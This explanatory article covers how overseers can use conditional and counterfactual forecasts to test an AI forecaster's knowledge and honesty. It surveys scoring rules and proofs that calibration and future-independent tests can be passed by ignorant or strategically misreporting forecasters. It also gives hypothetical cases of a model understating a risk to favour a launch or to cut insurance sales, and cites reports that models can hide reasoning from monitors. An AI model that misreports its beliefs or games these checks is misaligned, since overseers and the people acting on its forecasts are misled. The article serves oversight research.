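# Using conditional and counterfactual forecasts to check whether an AI is honest

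## What an overseer can and cannot learn from a forecast

A conditional or counterfactual forecast gives the probability of an event in a situation that may never occur. Economists, statisticians and AI researchers have asked whether an overseer, anyone who must decide how far to trust a forecaster, can use such forecasts to tell whether the forecaster knows its subject and whether it is honest. They ask because ordinary forecasts reveal little about either, even after the overseer has compared them with what happened.

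Suppose an AI model puts the chance of a payment system failing this year at 5%, and the system does not fail. This outcome only slightly favours the model's figure over a rival estimate of 30%, because a system with a 5% risk gets through the year 95% of the time and one with a 30% risk still does so 70% of the time. An overseer who began with even odds between the two figures should now put them at 95 to 70, or about 58% against 42%. If the rival figure is 10%, the odds become 95 to 90 and the overseer has learned almost nothing. A failure would have been more informative, favouring the 30% figure by six to one, but it would not have refuted the model's forecast, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty.

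More cases help, but slowly. Suppose the model gives each of a hundred unrelated systems a 5% chance of failure. The overseer should expect about five failures if the model is right and about ten if the true risk is 10%, but luck alone moves either count by two or three. Counting failures also can't show whether the model used any information about a particular system, because a model that had learned only that most systems survive most years could have given the same 5%.

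### Branches

A branch is one possible course of events from now on, and exactly one branch comes true. Suppose a forecaster gives three probabilities on Sunday evening: one for rain on Monday, one for rain on Tuesday if Monday is wet, and one for rain on Tuesday if Monday is dry. Monday turns out dry.

```
Sunday evening
├── Monday wet: 30%            overseer can score this
│   ├── Tuesday wet: 60%       overseer can never score this
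│   └── Tuesday dry: 40%       overseer can never score this
└── Monday dry: 70%            (what happened)
    ├── Tuesday wet: 20%       overseer can score this
    └── Tuesday dry: 80%       overseer can score this
```

The forecaster has given three separate numbers (30%, 60% and 20%; the rest follow by subtraction), and the overseer can test only two of them against the weather. The 60% goes untested, so the forecaster's record would look the same if that number had been 5% or 95%. The share that can be tested shrinks as the tree grows. Ten days of rain or no rain require 1,023 such numbers, of which the overseer can score ten. In the literature on testing forecasters, a theory is a complete set of forecasts, one for every possible history, that the forecaster hands over before any data arrive.

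On Sunday the 60% is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an event if some condition holds, when the condition may still come true. The formula is P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A). Here the forecaster gives a wet Monday a probability of 0.30 and two wet days 0.18, and 0.18 / 0.30 = 60%. By Monday night, Monday has stayed dry, so a forecast of how likely rain on Tuesday would have been after a wet Monday is now counterfactual, meaning that it concerns a situation the overseer knows not to hold. The term also covers situations that nobody will bring about, such as the release of a system that its developer has already decided to scrap. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) mentions a case from criminal justice. If a court jails a suspect because a model predicts further crimes, its decision prevents anyone from observing whether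 the suspect would have committed them if left free.

### Accurate, calibrated, coherent, honest

People who call a forecast "good" may mean any of four properties, and a forecaster can have some without the others.

A forecast is accurate to the extent that it puts high probability on what happens. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events to which it gives probability p, about a fraction p occur. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Olszewski's *Calibration and Expert Testing* (2015) describes how a forecaster who knows nothing about the process behind the data can pass calibration tests by choosing its numbers strategically.

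A set of reported probabilities is coherent if it follows the laws of probability. In an example from Fluri and colleagues, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must also give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. An overseer can check this before the tournament starts, but passing the check does not make either number right.

A report is honest if the stated probability is the one the forecaster believes. For an AI model, "belief" is shorthand for the estimate that its internal computation and its other behaviour support, though it is not always clear that there is exactly one. A report can be honest but badly wrong, or dishonest but accurate by luck.

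### Scoring a forecast

To measure accuracy, forecasting tournaments use numerical scores. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast p and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − x)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. ForecastBench, a running comparison of AI and human forecasters, converts its Brier scores to a scale on which 100% is perfect, 50% matches an uninformed guess and 0% is as wrong as possible, according to Epoch AI.

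FutureSearch's *AI takes people at their word* describes questions the company gave to Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, which could use only research from October 2025. One question was whether the Trump or Maduro government would confirm direct contact with the other by the end of 2025. Trump had just ordered all outreach to Venezuela to stop, and the model gave a 10% chance of confirmed contact. Trump called Maduro on November 21, and both confirmed the call. The Brier score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, more than three times the penalty for a forecast of 50%.

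The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened:

Logarithmic score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The logarithmic score is also zero for a perfect forecast, and it has no lower limit. The same model gave a 3% chance that Israel and Lebanon would announce direct negotiations by the end of December, after reading that Lebanon's parliament speaker had declared a US initiative "collapsed". The talks took place on December 3, so the model scored ln(0.03) ≈ −3.51, whereas a forecast of 50% would have scored −0.69. The logarithmic score penalizes near-certain forecasts that prove wrong far more heavily than the Brier score does, and a forecast of 0% for an event that occurs scores minus infinity.

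Both scores can also differ between forecasters who are equally well calibrated. In the town with 30% rainy days, a forecaster who always says 30% has an average Brier score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A second forecaster says 60% on half the days and 0% on the other half, and it rains on 60% of the days in the first group and none in the second. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has an average score of 0.12.

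Overseers favour these two scores because each is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster who wants the best expected score does best by stating its true belief. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when p = q. (For the logarithmic score, setting the derivative of q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) to zero gives the same answer.) Many natural-looking scores lack this property. For example, if the penalty is the absolute difference between p and x, a forecaster who believes 30% does best to say 0%.

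The margin can be small, however. For the payment system with a true risk of 5%, an honest forecast of 5% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.0475, compared with 0.05 for a forecast of 0%. The forecaster who said 0% will also score better in nineteen years out of twenty.

The derivation also assumes that q does not depend on the p that the forecaster reports. Suppose that engineers will repair the payment system if the forecast exceeds 10%, and that the repair cuts the risk from 30% to 1%. Any report up to 10% leaves the risk at 30%, and any higher report lowers it to 1%, so no report can match the risk that results from it. The model scores best by reporting just over 10%, around 11%, which matches neither risk. This problem does not arise when nobody acts on the forecast.

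A scoring rule also doesn't encourage honesty in forecasts that will never be scored. The overseer scores the 60% forecast for Tuesday only if Monday is wet. If the chance of a wet Monday is 30%, a forecaster who believes 60% but reports 90% expects an extra penalty of 0.30 × (0.90 − 0.60)² = 0.027. If the chance is 1%, the expected extra penalty for the same lie is 0.0009. For a counterfactual that can no longer come true, it is zero, so the rule gives the forecaster no reason to report its real estimate or any other particular number.

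### Two ways to be untrustworthy

A forecaster can mislead an overseer by bluffing or by misreporting. It bluffs when it chooses reports to pass a test without having the knowledge they imply, and it misreports when it knows the probabilities but states different ones.

Two models could both report a 5% risk for the payment system. One has no idea how the system works and says 5% because low numbers usually score well. The other has found a serious fault and estimates the risk at 40%, but says 5% because a higher number would delay a launch that it has some reason to favour. The overseer receives the same report from both, and if nothing goes wrong that year, both get the same good mark. A third model might have looked into the matter and sincerely but mistakenly believe the risk is 5%. Opus 4.6's forecast about Venezuela may well have been an ordinary error of this kind, since its written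 rationale treated Trump's order as a commitment that only a "dramatic reversal" could undo.

Bluffing and misreporting require different remedies. Against a bluffer, the overseer needs questions that a model cannot answer well without the relevant knowledge. These questions may be useless against a misreporter, which could answer them all accurately but selectively gives false answers. A long record of accurate forecasts is decent evidence that a model has knowledge, but it may also make a later false report believable. A model that admits it has only a base rate to offer is neither bluffing nor misreporting, even if it has little relevant knowledge.

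### The position in late 2026

Leading AI models still often answer when they do not know. AA-Omniscience tests a model's factual knowledge with 3,000 open questions and gives it no tools to look anything up. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists accuracy and guessing as separate components of the result. The guessing rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right, which also include those it declined to answer or answered only partially. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate in November at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the same test, so broad knowledge evidently does not make a model likely to admit when it does not know.

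The habit is achievable, though. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top AA-Omniscience result in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gave its guessing rate as 11%, up from 4% for the previous Gemini 4 Argon. These figures cover factual questions, not forecasts, and some of the wrong answers must be sincere mistakes, so they show how much bluffing is possible more than how much occurs.

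It is getting harder for an overseer to judge a model's honesty by reading its reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), finds that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported the main measurements in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes; for earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.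 AISI told the models to leave the content out, and has no figure for how often they do so unprompted. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without written working could presumably also work out a failure probability that way, then write out reasoning for a different one.

AI forecasters have about caught up with the people who might have checked them. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI systems in its tournament with a team of ten professional forecasters on identical questions, where a score of zero means equal performance. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, over 99 questions (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual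 AI system, down from nine in the spring.

ForecastBench supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier article, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human figures come from a single round in 2024, so improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline. The objection is fair, and the institute concedes that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time. But the objection does not apply to the Metaculus comparison, where people and machines faced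 the same questions in the same season.

A forecaster can score well on prediction-market questions by repeating the market price, so a good score doesn't show an overseer that the forecaster has any knowledge of its own about the events. ForecastBench gives each forecaster the current market price for these questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of August 11. Among those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 had scored worse than the price they received, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. A program that only repeated the price would have finished ahead of those 442.

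## How a forecaster who knows nothing can pass tests based on outcomes

A forecaster with no market price to copy can still build a good record by using its own past forecasts and the outcomes that followed. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes the problem with a tester, Alice, and a forecaster, Bob, who may know the true probabilities or may know nothing. Each period ends in an outcome of 1 or 0, such as rain or no rain. Alice chooses a test, which is a rule for deciding whether to reject Bob given any forecasts and outcomes. Bob learns the rule before he makes his forecasts and the outcomes arrive.

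### Correcting the running error

Suppose Alice compares Bob's average forecast with the fraction of periods in which the outcome was 1, and rejects him if the gap is still large after many periods. If Bob reports the true probabilities, he will almost certainly pass, because chance errors average out over many periods.

An ignorant Bob can pass too. He keeps a running total of his errors, counting each error as the forecast minus the outcome. When the total is below zero his forecasts have run too low, so he forecasts 1. When it is above zero he forecasts 0, and when it is exactly zero he forecasts 0.5. If the outcomes are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, his record looks like this:

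| Period | Total before | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 4 | +0.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |

From the end of the first period on, the sum of Bob's errors is always −0.5 or +0.5. When it is −0.5, he forecasts 1, so his next error is 0 or +1 and the sum either stays the same or rises to +0.5. When it is +0.5, he forecasts 0, so his next error is 0 or −1 and the sum either stays the same or falls to −0.5. After 100 periods, his average error is therefore ±0.5 / 100 = ±0.005, whatever the outcomes were.

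From the second period on, Bob just repeats the previous outcome. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) reaches almost the same rule using the example of a basketball player's free throws. If a forecaster always predicts the same result as the last shot, then after T shots the average forecast is within 1/T of the player's success rate, even if one shot has no bearing on the next.

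They also give an argument that extends to harder tests. Let S be the total so far of outcomes minus forecasts, p the next forecast and y the next outcome. The new total, squared, is

(S + y − p)² = S² + 2S(y − p) + (y − p)²

Bob can always make the middle term zero or negative by choosing p = 1 if S is positive and p = 0 if S is negative. The last term is at most 1, so the squared total grows by at most 1 each period. After T periods, the total is at most √T and the average error is at most 1/√T. This bound is looser than the one above, but the same reasoning works when Bob has to keep many totals small at once.

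Bob's average Brier score in the table is 0.65, far worse than the 0.25 he would get by always saying 50%. The natural response is to look for a stricter test.

### Calibration on every sequence

Calibration is stricter because Alice looks separately at the periods in which Bob gave each forecast. In the table, he forecast 1 three times but the outcome was 1 only once, so he would fail.

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that an ignorant Bob can also pass this test on every possible sequence if he can choose his forecasts at random. Without randomising, he can't be sure of passing. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, give a simple sequence that defeats him, in which it rains whenever his forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points. If Bob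 instead draws each forecast at random from a probability distribution, the weather may depend on that distribution and on all his earlier forecasts, but not on the number he is about to draw.

The shortest proof is one that Sergiu Hart suggested in 1995 and wrote up in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022). It measures calibration error as

K = Σ (n_d / T) × |r_d − d|

where T is the number of days, n_d is the number of days on which Bob forecast d, r_d is the fraction of those days on which it rained, and the sum runs over all the forecasts he used.

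Suppose first that Bob knows the rule that produces the weather, which may involve chance. Each day he works out the probability of rain and rounds it to the nearest 10%. For example, he says 70% when the true probability is between 65% and 75%. Over enough days with a 70% forecast, luck shifts the frequency of rain by no more than about 5 points. It therefore rains on between 60% and 80% of those days, and Bob's error is at most 10 points.

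But Bob doesn't know the rule, so Hart uses the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It applies to games in which each player has finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. If Bob has a good enough reply to every strategy of his opponent, then he also has a single strategy that is good enough against all of them. For example, suppose an opponent hides a coin and Bob has to guess which side is up. If he knows how often the opponent chooses heads, he can call the likelier side and win at least half the time. If he doesn't know, he can toss his own coin to decide and still win half the time against any opponent. The forecasting game is also finite, as long as Bob uses a limited set of forecasts over a fixed number of days. He had a good reply to every weather rule, so he has one randomised strategy that is good against all of them.

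The proof also shows how many days are enough. With N evenly spaced forecasts to choose from and T days, rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the expected error and luck adds at most ½√(N/T). When T = N³, each bound is 1/(2N), for a total of 1/N. A thousand days are therefore enough for an expected error of at most 10 percentage points, and a million days for at most 1 point. The proof shows that the strategy exists but doesn't construct it, though later papers construct explicit ones. According to Hart, several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and seven years passed between the technical report and publication.

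Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* that Alice should judge expertise by the Brier score. Its average splits into a calibration part, which Bob can always make small, and a refinement part, which depends on how well he separates rainy days from dry ones. This works well for ranking forecasters, but it doesn't give Alice a pass mark. If each day's rain is a fair coin toss, even a perfectly informed Bob expects to score 0.25, and Alice will reject him if she insists on 0.20 or lower. Foster and Vohra (2011) make the same point about the logarithmic score in *Calibration*: the best attainable average depends on how unpredictable the process is, which Alice doesn't know.

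### From calibration to every test of this kind

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that using tests other than calibration would not help Alice. If a test accepts or rejects based on a series of forecasts and outcomes, and does not reject a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, Bob can produce forecasts that pass it on every sequence of outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this result to tests with no deadline, where Alice may reject Bob at any date. In their version, Bob hands over a whole theory at the start. Their theorem needs three definitions.

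A test passes the truth with probability 1 − ε if Alice rejects Bob's theory with probability at most ε whenever the outcomes follow it. This must hold for every theory he might submit.

A test is future-independent if, whenever Alice rejects a theory on some date, she would also have rejected any other theory that made the same forecasts up to that date. Any test that uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts along the realised branch qualifies. A future-independent test can also use some forecasts from unrealised branches. In the earlier two-day example, Monday was dry, but Alice may still use the 60% forecast for Tuesday after a wet Monday. She may do so once Tuesday is over, but not on Monday night.

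Bob can ignorantly pass a test with probability 1 − ε if he can draw a theory at random in a way that, for every possible history of outcomes, Alice rejects the theory with probability at most ε. The probability comes entirely from Bob's random draw.

Olszewski and Sandroni's Proposition 1 then states, for any ε from 0 to 1 and any δ that is greater than 0 and no greater than 1 − ε:

*If a future-independent test passes the truth with probability 1 − ε, a forecaster can ignorantly pass it with probability 1 − ε − δ.*

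If a test guarantees a fully informed expert at least a 95% chance of passing, someone who knows nothing can get his own chance as close to 95% as he likes. More data doesn't help Alice, since the result holds however long she waits.

The proof again uses a game, this time between Bob and Nature, the literature's name for whatever produces the outcomes. Nature chooses an infinite sequence of outcomes, Bob chooses a theory, and both may choose at random. Bob wins if Alice never rejects his theory. Suppose he knows the odds with which Nature picks its sequence. Those odds determine the probability of a 1 after every history, so they give him a theory to submit. That theory is true, so he wins with probability at least 1 − ε. By the minimax theorem, there is then a single way for Bob to choose a theory at random that does almost as well whatever Nature does, even if Nature picks one fixed sequence.

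In this last step, both players now have infinitely many strategies, and the theorem can fail in such games. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the higher one wins, every number can be beaten, but no strategy does well against all numbers. Olszewski and Sandroni therefore use Ky Fan's version of the theorem, which allows infinitely many strategies under certain conditions. To meet those conditions, they limit Bob to a finite set of forecasts in each period. The sets become finer over time, so that the total effect of rounding lowers his chance of passing by less than δ.

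The proof uses future-independence only to establish the other condition. Suppose the theories in a series agree with some final theory for longer and longer, the first for ten days, the next for a hundred, and so on. If Alice rejects the final theory, she does so on a particular day, using only forecasts up to that day. Every theory that agrees with the final one through that day made the same forecasts, so she must reject those theories too. Bob therefore never has a series of acceptable theories that leads to an unacceptable one. If Alice could also use forecasts about later days, she might accept every theory in the series and reject the final one, and the proof would fail. The proof still works if she can look only a fixed distance ahead, such as thirty days.

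The proposition covers tests much more demanding than calibration. In one, Alice compares Bob's theory with a rival made by raising each of his forecasts of 50% or less by ten percentage points and lowering the others by the same amount. She rejects Bob's theory unless the data come to favour it overwhelmingly over the rival. Bob can pass this test with high probability even if he knows nothing.

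Alice could also run many tests at once. Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, considers checks that compare forecasts with frequencies on selected days, such as all days that follow rain. Bob has a single method that passes every such check on Alice's list, even if the list is infinite and includes every check a computer could carry out. For a list that long, however, no computer could produce his forecasts. Lehrer shows how to construct this method, which is essentially the running-error trick with a separate total for each check. Each new forecast offsets the errors that have built up on all the checks together.

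She could also test Bob's forecasts by having a sceptic bet on the outcomes. In Vovk and Shafer's version, the sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets at the odds Bob's forecasts imply, without ever going into debt. If the sceptic becomes very rich, the forecasts were bad. But if Bob knows the betting strategy, he can randomise his forecasts so that the sceptic almost certainly does not get rich. He doesn't need to randomise if the bets vary continuously with his forecast. Vovk and Shafer suggest calling such forecasts "descriptions of the past rather than predictions of the future".

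Finally, Alice could postpone her verdict until she has seen an infinite record. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) shows that Bob can still pass if he forecasts one period at a time and her test is Borel, a class that includes practically any rule she could write down. Shmaya's one exception relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that lets mathematicians assert that an object exists without constructing it.

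### What the result assumes

Bob needs to know either which test Alice will run or, if she draws it at random, the odds of each test. If he knows the odds, he can treat the random draw as a single test and prepare for that. If he knows neither, the guarantee disappears. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no single way of drawing theories works against every future-independent test that passes the truth at least half the time. Keeping the test secret therefore has some value, but an AI developer who publishes its scoring method loses that protection.

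Alice also has to be willing to accept any true theory, however dull. Without this requirement, she could design a test that nobody can fool by rejecting everyone. Even a dull theory can be useful. If an expert correctly reports that past share prices are no guide to future ones, Alice can stop looking for patterns. Admitting only theories whose forecasts stay within a fixed range, such as 20% to 80%, doesn't help her screen out ignorant forecasters, though certain other restrictions do.

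Fining Bob when his theory fails doesn't reliably deter him if he is ignorant. Suppose Alice pays him for his theory and fines him $100 if she ever rejects it, using a test that passes the true theory with 95% probability. An informed Bob expects to lose at most $5 in fines, so he will accept any fee of $5 or more. An ignorant Bob can keep his expected fine to $5 plus a fraction of a cent, whatever the outcomes, so he will accept any fee above $5. Raising the fine to $1 million doesn't help, because the lowest fee that an informed Bob is sure to accept rises in proportion.

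The result shows that a forecaster can pass without knowing anything. It doesn't show that forecasters with good records got them this way, and most of the proofs don't give a method that Bob could actually run. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) still cites the impossibility result as the starting point for this field, and notes that it does not extend to comparing two experts to find out which is better informed.

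### A forecaster who knows and still misleads

So far we have assumed that Bob knows nothing. A Bob who knows the probabilities and misreports them can also pass a calibration test, and he has more to gain from doing so. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) studies an informed sender whose interests differ from the receiver's. As long as the sender's forecasts so far are calibrated, the receiver believes the next one and acts on it. Otherwise, the sender incurs a penalty.

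In their first example, each day's weather has an 80% chance of matching the day before. An honest sender gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. In their ten-day illustration, it rains on four of the five days with an 80% forecast and one of the five with a 20% forecast, so the honest sender passes. Another sender says only 60% or 40%. It rains on three of the five 60% days and two of the five 40% days, so this sender passes too, although it held back much of what it knew. To keep passing in the long run, it can say 60% on two-thirds of the days when the true chance is 80% and on one-third of the days when it is 20%, and 40% on the rest, since 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

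A third sender forecasts 100% and 0% and fails, because one of the 100% days was dry. In general, when the process has stable long-run statistics, a calibrated sender can blend the true probabilities but can't push them further apart. Jain and Perchet prove that the forecasts that pass the test in the long run are exactly those that such blending can produce, known as mean-preserving contractions of the truthful forecasts.

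Blending can involve individual forecasts that are flatly false. In another of their examples, a financial platform knows each day that the chance of a good market is either 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts improve its reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site for longer. For some weightings of these two goals, the best strategy that keeps its forecasts calibrated is to announce only 15% or 85%. On days when it knows the chance is 5%, it says 15% eight times out of nine and 85% one time out of nine. Users who check its record will find that the market was good on 85% of the days when it announced 85%.

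Jain and Perchet show that, if the penalty for failing the test is high enough, an informed sender's best long-run payoff is the same as in the standard economic model of persuasion, in which a sender can commit in advance to a rule for releasing information. An ignorant sender can also stay calibrated, but it can generally guarantee itself only a lower payoff, because it doesn't know which days to blend.

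Jain and Perchet also prove that someone who acts on calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as they would have by taking any one fixed action throughout. This protects the receiver, but sometimes very little. Suppose a company runs 200 payment systems, of which 100 have a 5% risk of failure and 100 have a 35% risk. A failure costs $100,000 and insurance costs $15,000 per system, so the company insures any system with a forecast above 15%. With honest forecasts, it insures the risky half, and its expected cost is $2 million. Now suppose the forecasting model has an incentive to keep insurance sales down. It forecasts 15% for all the safe systems and 50 of the risky ones, and 35% for the rest. Of the 150 systems at 15%, the company should expect 5 + 17.5 = 22.5 to fail, which is exactly 15%. The model is still calibrated, but 50 risky systems go uninsured and the expected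 cost rises to $3 million, the same as if the company had ignored the forecasts and insured everything.

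## What forecasts on unrealised branches add to a test

If Bob gives Alice a complete theory at the start, she can judge him on more of his forecasts. In a future-dependent test, she may reject him on some date partly because of his forecasts for later dates, including those that depend on outcomes nobody has seen yet. For instance, Olszewski and Sandroni point out that she could reject him today because of his forecast for the day after tomorrow conditional on rain tomorrow.

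No data exist yet on that forecast, but Alice uses it only to decide how to interpret the data she already has. A theory that treats the outcomes as fair coin tosses gives every eight-period history a probability of 1/256, so whichever history occurs was very unlikely, even if the theory is true. For each theory, Alice therefore has to choose in advance which unlikely histories will count against it, and her choice can depend on every forecast in the theory.

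Dekel and Feinberg (2006), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, were the first to prove that a test of this kind can accept the true forecast while leaving an ignorant forecaster no strategy that reliably passes. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, then gave an explicit example, the global category test.

### Two theories with the same forecasts so far

The global category test uses an infinite list of paths, where a path is an infinite sequence of outcomes. Suppose first that the list has just one path, on which every outcome is 0. For any theory that Bob submits, Alice works out a cut-off, which is the smallest number of periods t for which

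P(the first t outcomes are all 0, but a 1 comes later) ≤ 1/2^(k+1)

Bob's theory implies the probability, and Alice chooses k, a whole number. A higher k makes her less likely to reject a true theory. With k = 7, the limit is 1/256. She rejects the theory if the data begin with at least t zeros followed by a 1.

Theory A describes a fair coin for ever. Theory B describes a fair coin for eight periods and then zeros with certainty. They give these probabilities to t zeros followed at some point by a 1:

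| t | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4/256 | 3/256 |
| 7 | 2/256 | 1/256 |
| 8 | 1/256 | 0 |

Under theory A, a 1 is certain to appear eventually, so each figure is the chance of t zeros in a row. Under theory B, eight zeros in a row have a probability of 1/256, but no 1 can follow them, so Alice subtracts 1/256 from each figure. The cut-off is therefore 8 zeros for A and 7 for B.

Suppose seven zeros arrive, followed by a 1. Alice rejects B but not A, although both theories forecast 50% in all eight periods. A future-independent test would have to treat the two theories alike. B has the lower cut-off because of its forecasts for the periods after eight zeros, which became counterfactual when the eighth outcome was a 1.

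Both theories gave this history a probability of 1/256, so the data don't favour A. The verdicts differ because Alice in effect compares each theory with a different rival. B's rival predicts seven zeros, a 1 and then zeros for ever, so the data are 256 times as likely under the rival as under B. A's rival predicts at least eight zeros, so the 1 in eighth place refutes it. Olszewski and Sandroni build a full test on this principle, in which Alice constructs the rival from Bob's entire theory.

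Looking a fixed distance ahead is not enough to find these cut-offs. Suppose theory C agrees with B for the first 1,000 periods and then goes back to a fair coin. Under C, a 1 is certain to come eventually, even after eight zeros, so C has a cut-off of 8 and is not ruled out by the data that ruled out B. To tell B from C, Alice has to look beyond period 1,000, and another theory could make the same switch after a million periods.

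### Why no bluff is safe on every path

Alice set the cut-off so that, if Bob submits the true theory, the chance that she rejects him is at most 1/256. If he is ignorant, he needs a cut-off higher than the number of zeros before the first 1. He is playing the game in which two players each name a whole number and the higher one wins.

He can name a very high number. Suppose his theory gives a 99% chance that the process is a fair coin and a 1% chance that it produces 1,000 zeros and then becomes a fair coin. The probability that the first 1 comes after at least t zeros stays above 1/256 until t reaches 1,002. But every theory has a finite cut-off, because this probability shrinks towards 0 as t grows.

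Choosing his theory at random doesn't protect him from rejection. Whatever distribution he draws it from, there is some number that his cut-off exceeds at most 1% of the time. If that number is 5,000, for example, and the data turn out to be 5,000 zeros followed by a 1, Alice rejects his theory with a probability of at least 99%.

Alice needs the complete theory to prevent Bob from naming infinity. If she saw only his forecasts along the realised branch, she could work out the probability his theory gave to the zeros so far, but not how much of it belonged to paths on which a 1 comes later. At best, she could reject him if a 1 followed a run of zeros to which he had given a probability of 1/256 or less. Bob could then avoid rejection with a theory that gives a 99% chance to a fair coin and a 1% chance to zeros for ever, because every run of zeros, however long, would have a probability above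 1%. With the complete theory, she can see that no 1 ever comes in the 1% case, so she leaves it out. The remaining probability after t zeros is 0.99/2^t, which first falls below 1/256 when t is 8, so the cut-off is 8.

### The full list of paths

The full test replaces the single path with a list of paths such that, whatever the outcomes so far, at least one path on the list begins with them. The sequences with only finitely many 1s form such a list. Alice can order them by the position of the last 1, starting with all zeros, then a 1 followed by zeros, and so on.

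The cut-off for path i is the smallest t at which Bob's theory gives a probability of at most 1/2^(k+i) to data that match the path for t periods and depart from it later. Alice rejects the theory if the data match any listed path up to its cut-off and then depart from it.

A true theory is safe because the limits add up to very little:

1/2^(k+1) + 1/2^(k+2) + 1/2^(k+3) + … = 1/2^k

With k = 7, the probability that Alice rejects a true theory is at most 1/128, or about 0.8%. In Olszewski and Sandroni's version, she rejects a theory only if it fails for every k. The probability of rejecting a true theory is then at most 1/2^k for every k, so it is zero, but Alice needs an infinite record to reach a verdict. If she uses a single value of k, she can reject after finitely many days.

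An ignorant Bob faces the same danger on each listed path as on the path of zeros. Whatever random method he uses to draw theories, the test will almost certainly reject him if the data follow the path for long enough and then leave it. Every history is continued by some listed path, so he remains at risk of rejection at every date.

Olszewski and Sandroni express this with a notion of size from topology. A set of paths is nowhere dense if every finite history has a finite extension after which no path is in the set. A first-category set is the union of a finite or infinite list of nowhere dense sets, and topologists regard such sets as small. By the theorem, for any random way of drawing theories, Bob fails the full test with certainty on every path outside some first-category set.

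### Dekel and Feinberg's proof

The earlier result uses the same notion of size. In *A True Expert Knows which Question Should be Asked*, a first draft, Dekel and Feinberg (2004) had Alice ask Bob to name a small set of sequences that he is sure will contain the data. If he knows that a coin gives 1 two-thirds of the time, he can name the sequences in which the share of 1s tends to 2/3. That set is of the first category, and the data will fall in it with probability 1.

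They prove that every theory gives probability 1 to some first-category set, and that most other theories, in the same topological sense, give that set probability 0. If Bob always submits the same wrong theory, he will therefore fail under most of the processes that might be generating the data. This result doesn't yet cover a Bob who randomises, and Olszewski and Sandroni pointed out that he could pass some tests of this kind.

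Dekel and Feinberg close the gap with the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it. If it holds, there is a set L that contains too many sequences to fit in an infinite list, but any first-category set contains no more of them than such a list can hold. Alice starts with a first-category test and adds a rule that rejects Bob if the data turn out to be a sequence in L, unless his theory gave that exact infinite sequence a positive probability.

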